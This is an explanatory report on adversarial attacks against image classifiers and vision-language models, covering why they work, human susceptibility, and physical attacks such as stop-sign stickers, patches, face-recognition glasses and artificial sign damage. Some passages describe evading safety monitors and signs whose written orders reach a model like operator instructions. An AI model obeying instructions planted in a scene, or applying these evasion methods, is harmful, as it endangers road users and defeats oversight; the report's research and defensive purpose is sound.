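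Geometry also does not explain why separately trained networks misclassify the same altered pictures. A 2019 experiment found that changing the training pictures without changing the number of pixels makes a large difference, whereas it should make little difference if geometry were the whole cause.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

That experiment comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which defines a feature as any number computed from a picture. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a feature g is scaled to average zero. The feature is useful if the average of y × g(x) over pictures x is above zero, because it then tends to point to the right class. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every picture. A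 useful feature that is not robust helps classify ordinary pictures, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class.

A machine could learn to recognise dogs by a faint texture that happens to be more common in photographs of dogs, just as it can learn to recognise cows by the grass around them. People can see the grass but don't notice the texture, so a change to the texture could alter the machine's answer without their noticing.

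The researchers then tested whether an attack inserts predictive patterns. They slightly altered each training picture in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, until a standard classifier gave it a new label. For example, a dog might become a "cat". They stored each picture under its new label, so the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network from scratch on this collection and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

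If the alterations were meaningless quirks of the first classifier, the new network should have scored about 10 percent, the same as guessing. It scored 63.3 percent when the researchers chose the new labels at random. In a stricter version, they gave every picture in a class the same wrong label, so that all dogs were labeled "cat" and a network relying on the visible shapes would learn the wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7 percent, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the scores were 87.9 percent with random labels, 64.4 percent in the stricter version and 96.6 percent after ordinary training.

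In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures to contain mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network that resisted attacks far better, although neither the number of pixels nor the training method had changed. The weakness therefore depends partly on which patterns the data contain.

This also helps explain why changes that fool one network often transfer to others, since networks trained on similar pictures are likely to learn similar patterns. Among five network designs, those that learned most from the apparently mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by attacks built on the original classifier. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that changes transfer particularly well when the attacker builds them on a network trained on attacked pictures. Such a network responds to more general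 features, whereas changes built on an ordinary network tend to depend on the narrower features that network uses.

Predictive patterns are not the only cause. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not use such patterns and from which a new network learns nothing. They also cite Gabriel Goh's finding that a small part of the accuracy in the random-label test can come from visible features that leaked into the altered pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that a pattern may be useful under one training method but not others, and proposes counting a pattern as useful only if it is useful across methods. This is a fair point about what should count as a feature of the world, but it gives a carmaker little reassurance, because the car's detector was trained in one particular way and can be attacked through whatever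 it learned.

### Too many features in too few dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store what they have learned. Each layer produces a list of numbers, and a feature such as "has wheels" often corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. With 512 numbers, only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but the widely used network ResNet-18 reads a thousand ImageNet classes from a list of that length, so some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the resulting disturbance interference.

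Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the signal that the network reads for feature j as

signal for j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all other features i

Each a is how strongly a feature is present, and each v is that feature's direction. The product vⱼ · vᵢ is 0 for directions at right angles and 1 for identical ones. Suppose seven features share two dimensions and are evenly spaced around a circle, so neighbours are about 51 degrees apart and their product is 0.62. If feature j is absent but both its neighbours are present at strength 0.4, the network's value for feature j is still 2 × 0.4 × 0.62, or about 0.5. Ordinary inputs activate few features at once, which keeps this interference low, but an attacker can create combinations that never occur naturally.

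To test this, the researchers invented a task in which each input lists pieces of evidence for several classes, and the right answer is the class with the largest total. This let them calculate the true class after every attack without asking a person. A small network had to compress the evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. The researchers calculated the most effective change from the resulting overlaps and compared it with the change that projected gradient descent found in 50 steps. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the agreement was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30.

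That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the gradient in a network this simple more or less has to point in the calculated direction. The attacks stopped working when the researchers removed the squeeze, which is stronger evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempts changed the network's answer without also changing the true class.

When the pieces of evidence were unrelated, networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently, and only 5 percent of attacks transferred between them. Linking the classes in pairs raised this to 33 percent. When all the classes were linked in a ring, so that neighbouring classes often appeared together, the networks arranged their features almost identically and 98 percent of attacks transferred.

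Image classifiers gave more mixed results. In a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10, a change that made the network label a truck as a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the one for "ship", as the overlaps predicted. The correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89 when the last layer had to read the ten classes from 2 numbers, but only 0.16 when it had 10. The first network was just 58.7 percent accurate, compared with 89.3 percent for the second, so the theory worked best for a network too inaccurate to be practical. However, a network can also end up with few effective dimensions when nobody limits them deliberately. A strong penalty on large weights, a common training aid, left one network with about six, and its correlation rose to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that interference is sufficient to cause adversarial examples but not necessary.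 Their evidence comes from artificial tasks and small image models.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested cause and effect in both directions using toy networks that store 100 features in 20 numbers. More crowding made the networks easier to attack, and training them on attacked inputs reduced the crowding. In a real ResNet-18, they could test only the second direction, and only indirectly. A separate program that breaks a network's activity down into individual features was more accurate on attack-resistant versions, which suggests less crowding. Attacked pictures also activated 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as clean ones did. But nobody had a way to reduce crowding directly in a real network and test whether that made it harder to attack.

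Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects this explanation with that of Ilyas and colleagues. He gave the same kind of toy network 30 strong features and 70 faint ones. The faint ones stood for patterns that an attacker can easily reverse. After training on attacked inputs, the network dropped exactly those 70. So a network may become less crowded because it drops fragile patterns. This result follows partly from the design, though, because an attack of fixed size drowns out faint signals first. The network also only had to reproduce its input, not classify anything.

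These explanations are compatible, since a network can learn fragile patterns, store them in overlapping directions and add up small changes to them almost linearly. Researchers do not yet know how much each contributes in a full-size detector. Engineers would need to know this to choose a remedy, because cleaning the training data and giving the network more room to store patterns address different causes.

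### When the picture changes and the answer does not

A recogniser can also fail by being too stable, keeping its label after the object has disappeared from the picture. This is called excessive invariance. Goodfellow and colleagues observed a mild form when they fed random static to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network assigned a probability above 50 percent to some digit in 98 percent of cases, with an average confidence of 93 percent.

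Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual attack by changing a picture heavily while keeping the machine's answer the same. The change must exceed a set minimum, and each step lowers the penalty for the correct label instead of raising it. On CIFAR-10, the pictures turned into coloured noise, yet a ResNet-18 still gave the original label with a confidence of almost 1. The largest changes had a Euclidean size of 16, equivalent to moving every pixel value by 29 percent of the brightness range.

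Borji ran a pilot recognition test with five people, who made 260 judgements. They named 85 percent of the clean pictures correctly, 63 percent when the change had a size of 5, and 8 percent at a size of 16, where they chose "cannot tell" 83 percent of the time. The model's accuracy was 100 percent throughout, partly because the study kept only pictures that the model still labelled correctly. The human figures are rough, with just 12 judgements at the largest size, but the gap is too wide to be sampling error. Random noise of the same size made the pictures about as hard for people, so the model's certainty is the odd result.

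A safety monitor that looks for low confidence would miss these pictures, and two such monitors flagged none of them. A third monitor compared the network's internal activity with its activity on normal pictures and flagged all of them. When Borji included that monitor in the attack, its detection rate fell to zero. Training on attacked pictures did not help. A second network may be a better check, at least against an attacker who has not prepared for it. In a test with ten ImageNet classes, a network of another design gave the original label to only about 10 percent of the pictures.

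### Do such changes affect people?

*Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people can sometimes guess what a machine will call an adversarial picture, in tests on material ranging from static to photographs of 3D objects. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that people's guesses agreed only weakly with the machine's labels, and that agreement fell almost to chance once the experimenters controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. People had apparently been making educated guesses from clues such as colour. Even a correct guess does not show that a person sees the object as the machine labels it.

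Elsayed and colleagues tested whether changes designed to fool machines could also mislead 38 people. They built each change to fool ten networks at once, after blurring the networks' input much as the eye blurs the edges of a scene. Each change could alter a pixel by up to 32 brightness levels, enough to be visible. People saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns, and had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. As a control, the researchers flipped the change upside down before adding it, so that it was just as strong but no longer matched the picture.

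People made more mistakes with the matching change than with the upside-down one. In some trials neither answer was right, for example when a picture of an aeroplane had been altered towards "dog" and the choices were "cat" and "dog". In those trials, people chose the class the attacker was aiming for more often than chance. When people had unlimited time, the changes generally did not alter what they saw.

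The first experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) has the same design and number of participants in each task as the 2018 experiment, so it probably reports the same data and should not count as a replication. The matching changes raised the error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval). In a separate test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5 percent with the matching change and 8.9 percent with the control, but the researchers caution that such large changes may simply cover up important details.

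Their later experiments avoid this problem. About 390 people in each experiment compared two versions of the same picture for as long as they liked. For example, they might see an omelette altered towards "cat" in one version and "truck" in the other, and choose which looked more like a cat. The largest change allowed to any pixel ranged from 2 to 16 brightness levels. People chose the same version as the networks about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance.

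Even a budget of 2 levels had a measurable effect on people. In the experiment with changes towards two different classes, their choices at that budget matched the attack 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network not used to build the changes matched it 85.3 percent of the time. Some of the patterns that mislead networks therefore also influence people, which fits the idea that these patterns carry real information about the classes. But people give them very little weight when the object is in plain view. When asked to name the object, participants made few errors even at 16 levels.

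## Do large vision-language models see more as people do?

Many of the strongest general-purpose recognisers are now vision-language models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable, Google's Gemini and Kimi K3 are all of this kind, and anyone can download Kimi K3's weights. "Seeing as people do" can mean recognising as much as people do, making the same mistakes, or being as hard to fool. A model can do well on one of these and badly on the others.

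### From pixels to tokens

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a list of numbers. To let it read pictures, engineers add an image encoder, usually a vision transformer. *Anchored, Not Graded* (Zhang, Golovanevsky and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. The encoder cuts a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches, turns each patch into a list of 1,280 numbers and passes the lists through 32 layers. It then merges each block of four neighbouring patches into one token of 2,048 numbers. The language model receives these 64 image tokens and the question's tokens as one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time.

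Each image token covers 28 × 28 pixels, so the stop sign that was 25 pixels wide at 50 metres could fit inside one, along with some of the hedge behind it. A full camera frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels would become about 2,600 tokens, which take time to process. The 64 tokens of the small picture contain 131,072 numbers, nearly as many as the 150,528 in the picture itself, so the encoder doesn't have to discard much detail for lack of space. The details it keeps depend mainly on training, which mostly rewards the model for producing the right words, and the right caption rarely depends on whether a road sign is tilted by 20 degrees or 30.

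In return, the language model adds knowledge from a huge amount of text, for example that a child may run after a ball that rolls into the road. A user can tell it what to look for. It can also answer that it is not sure, which the classifier with three road signs could not do.

### Judging a slanted surface

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested the models' spatial perception with a task from research on human vision. Each picture shows two flat surfaces covered in polka dots that meet in a fold, like an open book. The pictures have no shading, colour or outline, so only the changing size and shape of the dots reveals the slant. The researchers combined ten slants, ten widths of view and two fold directions (towards the viewer or away), and tested the models on 400 pictures. The models had to give the angle in degrees, with a plus or minus sign for the direction of the fold.

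People make consistent errors on this task. In older experiments, they judged the slant to be about 56 percent of its true value, so a surface slanted at 50 degrees looked slanted at 28, and they got the direction of the fold right about 86 percent of the time. The models kept repeating a few round numbers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered −45 degrees for 301 of the 400 pictures, and a version of Qwen3.6 answered 0 for 274. Across 12 recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, the true slant explained at most 16 percent of the variation in the answers. These models got the direction of the fold right 46 to 58 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Their poor angle estimates might be due to an unfamiliar scale of degrees, but that would not explain why they failed to tell a ridge from a valley.

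The models retained information about the slant internally. For three small open models, Zhang and colleagues averaged the image tokens and used 2,000 training pictures to fit a simple linear formula that estimated slant from them. On new pictures, the formula accounted for 83 to 89 percent of the variation in slant. They conclude that the information reaches the language model, which then fails to put it into words. The formula, however, had been trained on the task. When Qwen2.5-VL-3B was trained on it too, its average error fell from 48.3 to 4.7 degrees. It also named the fold direction correctly 96.8 percent of the time, more often than people did, although its answers still bunched around certain values.

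Other information is already weak in the image tokens. Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, mixed two or three objects into one picture in seven ways and told open models which one to attend to. For several of the mixtures, the instructions had little effect, and probes of the image tokens found only faint traces of the information the models needed, so better instructions cannot fix that kind of failure.

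### Do they recognise more?

Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, ran six leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026, using the strongest suitable reasoning setting for each. The human scores come from the makers of the benchmarks. All figures in this selection are percentages:

| Ability | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
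|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising things | 98.9 | 77.0 | 71.5 | 69.6 | 70.9 |
| Telling similar things apart | 96.5 | 86.1 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 64.0 |
| Counting | 94.0 | 82.7 | 69.6 | 78.5 | 74.0 |
| Reading text | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.5 | 93.8 | 96.3 |
| Reasoning in 3D and across views | 94.1 | 89.6 | 75.2 | 66.8 | 76.8 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 88.1 | 80.8 | 75.8 | 71.2 | 71.6 |

The models read text about as well as people do but are well behind in recognition. The gap is probably smaller on everyday pictures, because Rasheed and colleagues preferred hard benchmarks on which models still had room to improve. Each figure also pools several tests, so the table doesn't show which objects the models miss. Newer models have since appeared, including Gemini 4 Argon, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists with a date of 13 October 2026.

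Some of these models can also do the work of an object detector. GPT-6 Astra scored 89.1 at drawing boxes around objects and Qwen3.8-Max 87.0, compared with 78.4 for a specialised detector, but Fable 5 scored only 31.1. Distances remain difficult, and Astra's error in estimating depth was about 40 percent larger than a specialised model's. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that, on another benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and Fable 5 scored 70 to 77 percent at locating things but only 52 to 56 percent at judging depth.

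Results on counting vary so much that a single score can mislead. In 2025 the best of fifteen models correctly answered 42.9 percent of CountQA's questions about cluttered photographs. Astra scored 82.7 percent on a group of counting tests, which suggests rapid progress, but it solved only 27.5 percent of the counting questions in *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and 65.6 percent of all 2,876 questions there. One question is how many eggs three trays can hold.

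Much of this difference comes from how the researchers chose the questions. Su and colleagues kept a question only if three people had all answered it correctly, and then removed those that models had already mastered. People therefore score 100 percent, and the models score lower than they would on an ordinary sample. But the scoring is generous, since a question counts as solved if any of three tries is right. A model with a 30 percent chance of answering each question correctly on a single try would also reach about 65.6 percent if its tries were independent. The benchmark is good evidence that the best models still fail some easy questions, but not of how often users will encounter such questions.

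*CountVideoBench* (2026) compares people and models more directly. Twenty people and a range of models saw the same ten frames from each of 104 videos and were asked to count the objects. People gave the exact number 90.8 percent of the time, while the best models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 26.9 percent of the time. However, the people had no time limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro dates from February 2026.

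### Do they make human mistakes?

Older vision-language models matched human error patterns on distorted pictures more closely than other networks did, but still not very closely. Newer studies look at which wrong answer a model gives.

For *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,586 pictures that each invite a particular wrong count, or decoy, which they wrote down in advance. If six bottles stand in packaging printed with "24", the decoy is 24. If the picture includes a mirror, the decoy may be double the true number. GPT-6 Astra gave the true count 43.1 percent of the time and a decoy 40.2 percent. The corresponding figures were 25.1 and 45.0 percent for Claude Fable 5.1, and 17.1 and 55.2 percent for Kimi K3. These scores are low partly because the researchers kept only pictures that three other leading models had miscounted.

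A short hint, such as an instruction to ignore numbers written in the picture, raised Astra's accuracy to 65.2 percent and cut its decoy answers to 17.0 percent. Unrelated or general hints produced at most a fifth of the gain. So Astra could often count the objects but did not choose the right way of counting without help. When the researchers put the same counting task into a realistic story that implied what to include, overall accuracy did not improve. Longer reasoning raised the accuracy of a Qwen3.8 model from 12.7 to 27.2 percent, but the gain from a hint also grew, from 9.0 to 20.8 percentage points.

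Knowledge of the world can cause errors. The *DecoyCount* paper describes an earlier test by An Vo and others, who edited pictures of familiar things so that the number of parts was wrong. The models of the time averaged 17 percent accuracy and mostly gave the usual number, such as four legs for a dog with five. People have expectations too, as the impossibly long horse showed, but someone who counts the legs one by one will normally get five.

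Models can also apply a name too broadly. Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *Would you still call this Dax?*, gave objects invented names, altered the objects in up to 20 steps and asked people and models whether the name still fitted. Thirty people made 2,400 judgements. Like the people, the models were more sensitive to changes in shape than in texture, but they still accepted the name for altered objects when people no longer did. The five models, which included GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now old, so this finding needs to be retested on newer ones.

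Gavrikov and colleagues compared newer open models with people on hybrid images, illusions that combine the coarse light and dark areas of one object with the fine detail of another. People named the coarse object 79.5 percent of the time, Gemma-4-12B 44.1 percent and InternVL3.5-8B 60.4 percent. The human figure is not a fixed standard, because what people see depends on viewing distance. The more worrying result for safety is that the scores the models gave their answers did not reflect that a picture supported two answers. A model that can write "I am not sure" may still give one answer a very high score when the evidence is split.

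### When words override the object

A model's ability to read makes it vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which someone places misleading words in front of the camera. In 2021, researchers stuck a paper "iPod" label on an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. Words visible in web pictures often appear in their captions too, so CLIP had probably learned to treat such words as good evidence of what a picture shows. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* describes a hypothetical military case in which a bomb-clearing robot overlooks a bomb labelled "soccer ball".

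Gavrikov and colleagues repeated the test of this conflict with 1,680 pictures, each showing one of 16 objects with the name of another written across it in large letters. The model had to choose the option that best described the image. Gemma-4-12B chose the object 93.4 percent of the time and InternVL3.5-8B 56.7 percent. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4 to 96.5 percent, depending on the model's size. People chose the object 67.5 percent of the time, so some models followed the word less than people did. However, a person who chose the word hadn't necessarily misread the picture, because a word that fills a picture is a reasonable description of it.

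Clearer instructions largely removed the problem. When told to go by the object, four of the models did so in 96.5 to 99.0 percent of cases, and when told to go by the text, they did so in 98.5 to 99.6 percent. At least in this test, an engineer can therefore defend a model against misleading labels with a line of instructions. But the models were fairly small open models, and the written words only named an object and did not include instructions to change the model's task.

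A sign that gives an order creates a different risk. The label on the bomb makes the robot misidentify an object, but a robot that reads "turn left here" may identify everything correctly and still do what a stranger wants. The words on the sign reach the language model in the same input sequence as the operator's instructions, so the model has to learn from training which words are orders and which are part of the scene. A car cannot ignore all written words, because it must obey "stop" and "road closed". It has to judge whether a sign is genuine and whether it applies, and tests of how well a model reads text do not measure that ability.

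### Invisible changes and commercial models

The pixel attacks described earlier also apply to image encoders. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of safety research on robots and vehicles, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) warn that many systems share the same few encoders. An image change that misleads CLIP's encoder, for example, may affect every model and robot that uses that encoder. One such attack is AnyAttack (2025), which they class as digital and white-box, meaning that the attacker edits the image file and has the encoder's weights.

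Companies such as OpenAI and Google do not publish the weights of their main models, so an attacker has to rely on transfer from an open encoder. Some transfer is likely, because many encoders learn from similar web pictures. But a service may shrink the picture first, which blends neighbouring pixels and can weaken a change tuned to individual pixels. The models also keep changing. Google DeepMind lists four successive versions of Gemini Flash, 3.5 to 3.8, dated between May and September 2026. An attack's success rate may differ from one version to the next, so a safety engineer would have to repeat the test after every update.

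### Do such models already control machines near people?

Large vision-language models already influence cars on public roads, since Waymo's model can prompt a car to change its route. For robots, Google DeepMind (2026) offers Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-language model that adds spatial and physical reasoning to Gemini 3.5 Flash. It accepts images, video, sound and text but produces only text, so another program has to turn its answers into movement. We can't infer from the model's availability how many robots use it around people.

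Rasheed and colleagues tested how well GPT-6 Astra and other models could find their way to objects in simulated rooms using only a camera view. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 78 percent of attempts, and the other models in 48 to 70 percent. Those rates are too low for a robot in a home to rely on such a model alone.

A fast controller or a guard can stop some bad decisions by a slower vision-language model, such as a path that would hit a wall. It is less useful against a false sign that sends a car down a legal but wrong street, because a guard that checks only physical limits and traffic laws would let that path through.

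## How have real objects been altered so that machines misidentify them?

The pixel attacks described so far require access to the image file. Someone who wants to mislead a passing car can usually change only a road sign or the light that falls on it. Researchers call this a physical attack, and at first they disagreed about whether it would work. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and others printed adversarial pictures, photographed the prints almost head-on with a phone, and found that the pictures still fooled a classifier. Other researchers then reported that such changes often stopped working when the viewpoint or the light varied.

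### Why a printed change often fails

Printing and photographing an altered image can obscure a small change. When researchers at Carnegie Mellon University altered photographs of faces to fool a face recogniser, they needed to change each pixel on the face by only 1.7 brightness levels on average. Printing and scanning such an image introduced an average error of 22.9 levels, more than ten times as much. Printers also cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show.

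A camera records less detail when an object is farther away. Suppose an attacker designs a change on a picture in which a stop sign is 224 pixels wide. When the sign is 50 metres away and 25 pixels wide, each camera pixel covers about 9 × 9 = 81 pixels of the design and records roughly their average. If the design raises some pixel values and lowers their neighbours, the changes mostly cancel. Viewing the sign from the side squeezes the pattern, and sun or shade changes all its colours. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* that an attack on an image file can also alter the background, which an attacker on the road does not control.

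### Designing for many views at once

The solution was to include these variations in the design. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, introduced a method called expectation over transformation. It searches for the altered colouring x′ that gives the highest value of

E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the object's original colouring, and t is one random variation in viewing conditions, such as a rotation combined with dimmer light and camera noise. t(x′) is the picture the camera would record of the altered object under those conditions, and P(y | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier assigns to the attacker's chosen label y. E is the average over many such variations. The second term measures how different the altered object looks from the original, and λ sets how much that difference counts against the design.

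Suppose one design makes the classifier give "speed limit" a probability of 0.99 from straight ahead but only 0.01 from the side and 0.01 in shade. The average logarithm of these probabilities is (−0.01 − 4.61 − 4.61) / 3, or about −3.1. A second design that reaches 0.70 under all three conditions averages −0.36, so the search selects it, although it is weaker from straight ahead. For a solid object, each variation also includes a computer rendering from a random angle.

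Athalye and colleagues found that making an alteration work under a wider range of conditions generally requires a larger change to the object, and the alteration is not guaranteed to work outside the chosen range. Eykholt and colleagues used the same kind of average, but took some of the variations from photographs of real signs because simulations can miss physical effects. They also confined the change to part of the sign's surface and penalised colours that a printer reproduces badly.

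### The turtle and the stop sign

Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with colours designed to make Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, label the turtle a rifle and the baseball an espresso. They had full access to the classifier's weights. They took 100 photographs of each object from different viewpoints. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and was right in 2. The figures for the baseball were 59, 31 and 10. The classifier had recognised prints with ordinary colours every time.

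The researchers judged that both objects were still identifiable, though they acknowledge that some designs were visibly altered. They used a colour-difference formula to limit visible change, rather than a test on people. They also assumed that the camera's distance would vary by only a fifth, whereas a car approaching a sign covers a far wider range.

Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign so that a neural network would read it as a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. Their main target, LISA-CNN, was a small network with three convolutional layers that was 91 percent accurate on its test set. The researchers had trained it themselves to distinguish 17 common American road signs and had full access to it.

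In the stationary test, researchers photographed the altered stop sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, and the network gave the intended wrong label in all 15. Some of these results were close. From 5 feet away at 45 degrees, "speed limit 45" scored 0.37 and "stop" scored 0.31. Stickers shaped like the words "love" and "hate" worked in 10 of the 15 positions. The furthest position was 40 feet (12 metres) away, but a car that brakes gently from 50 kilometres an hour must decide to stop at about 32 metres.

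For the drive-by test, the researchers mounted a phone on a car and drove towards the sign at up to 20 miles an hour, filming from about 250 feet (76 metres) away until they had passed it. They then ran every tenth frame through the classifier, which did not control the car. The stickers produced the intended wrong label in 84.8 percent of these frames, and a printed poster covering the whole sign did so in all of them.

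The researchers had also cropped each picture by hand so that the sign was placed as the network expected. With partly random crops, the stickers produced the intended wrong label in only 70 percent of cases, though the network gave some wrong label in 90 percent. A single sticker also made a larger network, Inception-v3, label a microwave as a phone in nine of ten positions. Eykholt and colleagues made the stickers resemble graffiti, which they expected people to ignore, but did not test this.

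A car's detector has to find the sign in an uncropped frame. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the altered signs did not fool the detectors of the time. But Eykholt and colleagues soon extended their method to the YOLO detector. Gupta and Passerone (2026) report in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* that an attack called ShapeShifter then used the same averaging to make Faster R-CNN consistently detect printed stop signs as other objects.

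### A sticker beside the object

An attacker can make a classifier misidentify an object without touching it. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a round sticker that makes a classifier label an image "toaster" when the sticker is anywhere in the scene. They designed it to work on average across random background pictures, positions, sizes and rotations, so the attacker does not need to know the scene in advance. They also dropped the requirement that the change be hard to see.

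Most of the evidence comes from digital tests. For each patch size, the researchers pasted the patch at random positions into 400 ImageNet pictures. They tested five classifiers. In some tests they had full access to the classifier, and in others they designed the patch using four classifiers and tested it on the fifth. The patches were far more effective than a photograph of a real toaster at making the classifiers report a toaster. In the physical demonstration, a classifier called VGG16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with a score of 97 percent, then "toaster" with a score of 99 percent once the sticker was placed beside the banana. The sticker also fooled a phone app it was not designed for, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

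A classifier gives only one label, so the most striking thing in view determines it. Brown and colleagues expected that a detector shown a banana and their sticker would put a box labelled "toaster" around the sticker and still find the banana. To hide an object from a detector, an attacker therefore has to do something else, such as lower the score of every box around the object. Gupta and Passerone describe a printed patch on a car's bonnet that hid the car from the detector YOLOv3.

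People can easily see such a patch, but they may take it for art, and in many systems nobody looks at the pictures. Brown and colleagues disguised their patch with a tie-dye look and kept much of its effect, but the survey *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022) concludes that better-hidden patches are generally less effective.

### Glasses, make-up and clothing

People attack face recognition either to avoid being recognised or to be taken for somebody else. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) describes printed spectacle frames, stickers and nose patches used in such attacks. The Carnegie Mellon team that made the frames had full access to the networks it attacked. Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of two networks trained to recognise their faces, one among 10 people and the other among 143. The team took 30 to 50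 photographs per session, at a fixed distance in a room without outside windows.

When the wearers tried to avoid recognition, the networks failed to identify them in 80 to 100 percent of the photographs. Impersonation was less reliable. In four of six pairings of wearer and target, the network named the target in at least 87 percent of the photographs, but in the other two it did so in only 16 percent. The printed fronts were visible, but people expect to see glasses on a face.

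Make-up attracts even less attention. *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup* (2021) tested make-up designed without access to the model under attack, using two cameras set up like a surveillance system. The system recognised people in 47.57 percent of frames without make-up, 33.73 percent with randomly chosen natural-looking make-up and 1.22 percent with the designed make-up. Even without make-up, it missed people in more than half the frames, though one recognised frame may be enough for a surveillance system to raise an alarm.

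Hiding a whole person from a pedestrian detector is harder in one respect, because clothes fold and the body turns. Gupta and Passerone describe a pattern resembling a QR code that hid pedestrians from infrared detectors across a range of viewing angles. They also report a specially shaped patch that worked against both infrared and ordinary cameras.

### Damage that looks natural

Neat rectangular stickers on a road sign look deliberate, but newer attacks imitate things that already happen to signs. In *Fall Leaf Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification*, Szefer (2024) used a fallen leaf, which an attacker could claim came from a nearby tree. In *Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* (2025), a search program finds the place on a sign where a patch of snow misleads the classifier most. Drivers easily notice the snow but can still read the sign.

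In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitated cracks, rust, dirt and peeling paint on signs. They trained an image generator on 4,529 pictures of damaged and undamaged signs until it could add realistic damage to a clean one. A search that used the classifier's scores, but not its weights, then tried up to about 450 variants of the damage on each sign, looking for one that made the classifier fail. Averaged over eight classifiers, the attack succeeded on 91 percent of the 604 pictures in one test set and 93 percent of the 309 in another. When the researchers tried the damaged signs on classifiers that the search had not used, average success fell to between 45 and 64 percent on the first set and between 28 and 41 percent on the second.

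Thirty-two people also rated how realistic the pictures looked on a scale from 1 to 5. Real signs scored 4.17 on average and signs with artificial wear scored 3.66, while two older attacks, a laser beam across the sign and an artificial shadow, scored 2.17 and 1.66. The participants did not have to say what the signs meant, so the study does not show whether drivers would still read every sign correctly.

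In a small physical test, Irshad and colleagues printed one type of sign, a speed limit of 50, and photographed it with a phone indoors and outdoors. They show examples that misled the classifier but give no success rate, and they did not test a vehicle.

In this work's main experiments, a generator produced the damage and a search selected it for its effect. Automotive Testing Technology International therefore overstated the result when it reported in September 2026 that the work demonstrated how naturally occurring damage can cause misclassification. On photographs of signs with real damage, an ordinary classifier was right 90.1 percent of the time. Most real wear therefore doesn't fool such a classifier, and an attacker would have to print or paint a rare pattern that does. Adding the artificial damage to the training pictures raised accuracy on signs with real damage to 95.4 percent,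 which may be the most useful result for road safety.

### Shadows and patches of light

Light can make a classifier misread a sign without leaving a mark on it. Gupta and Passerone describe an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30-kilometre-an-hour sign, which a classifier then read as 80. Much of the newer work adds the light to pictures by computer. In *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025) put artificial shadows, patches of light and obstructions on pictures from two sign collections. The most resistant classifiers contained a spatial transformer, a component that learns to crop and straighten the picture before the rest of the network classifies it.

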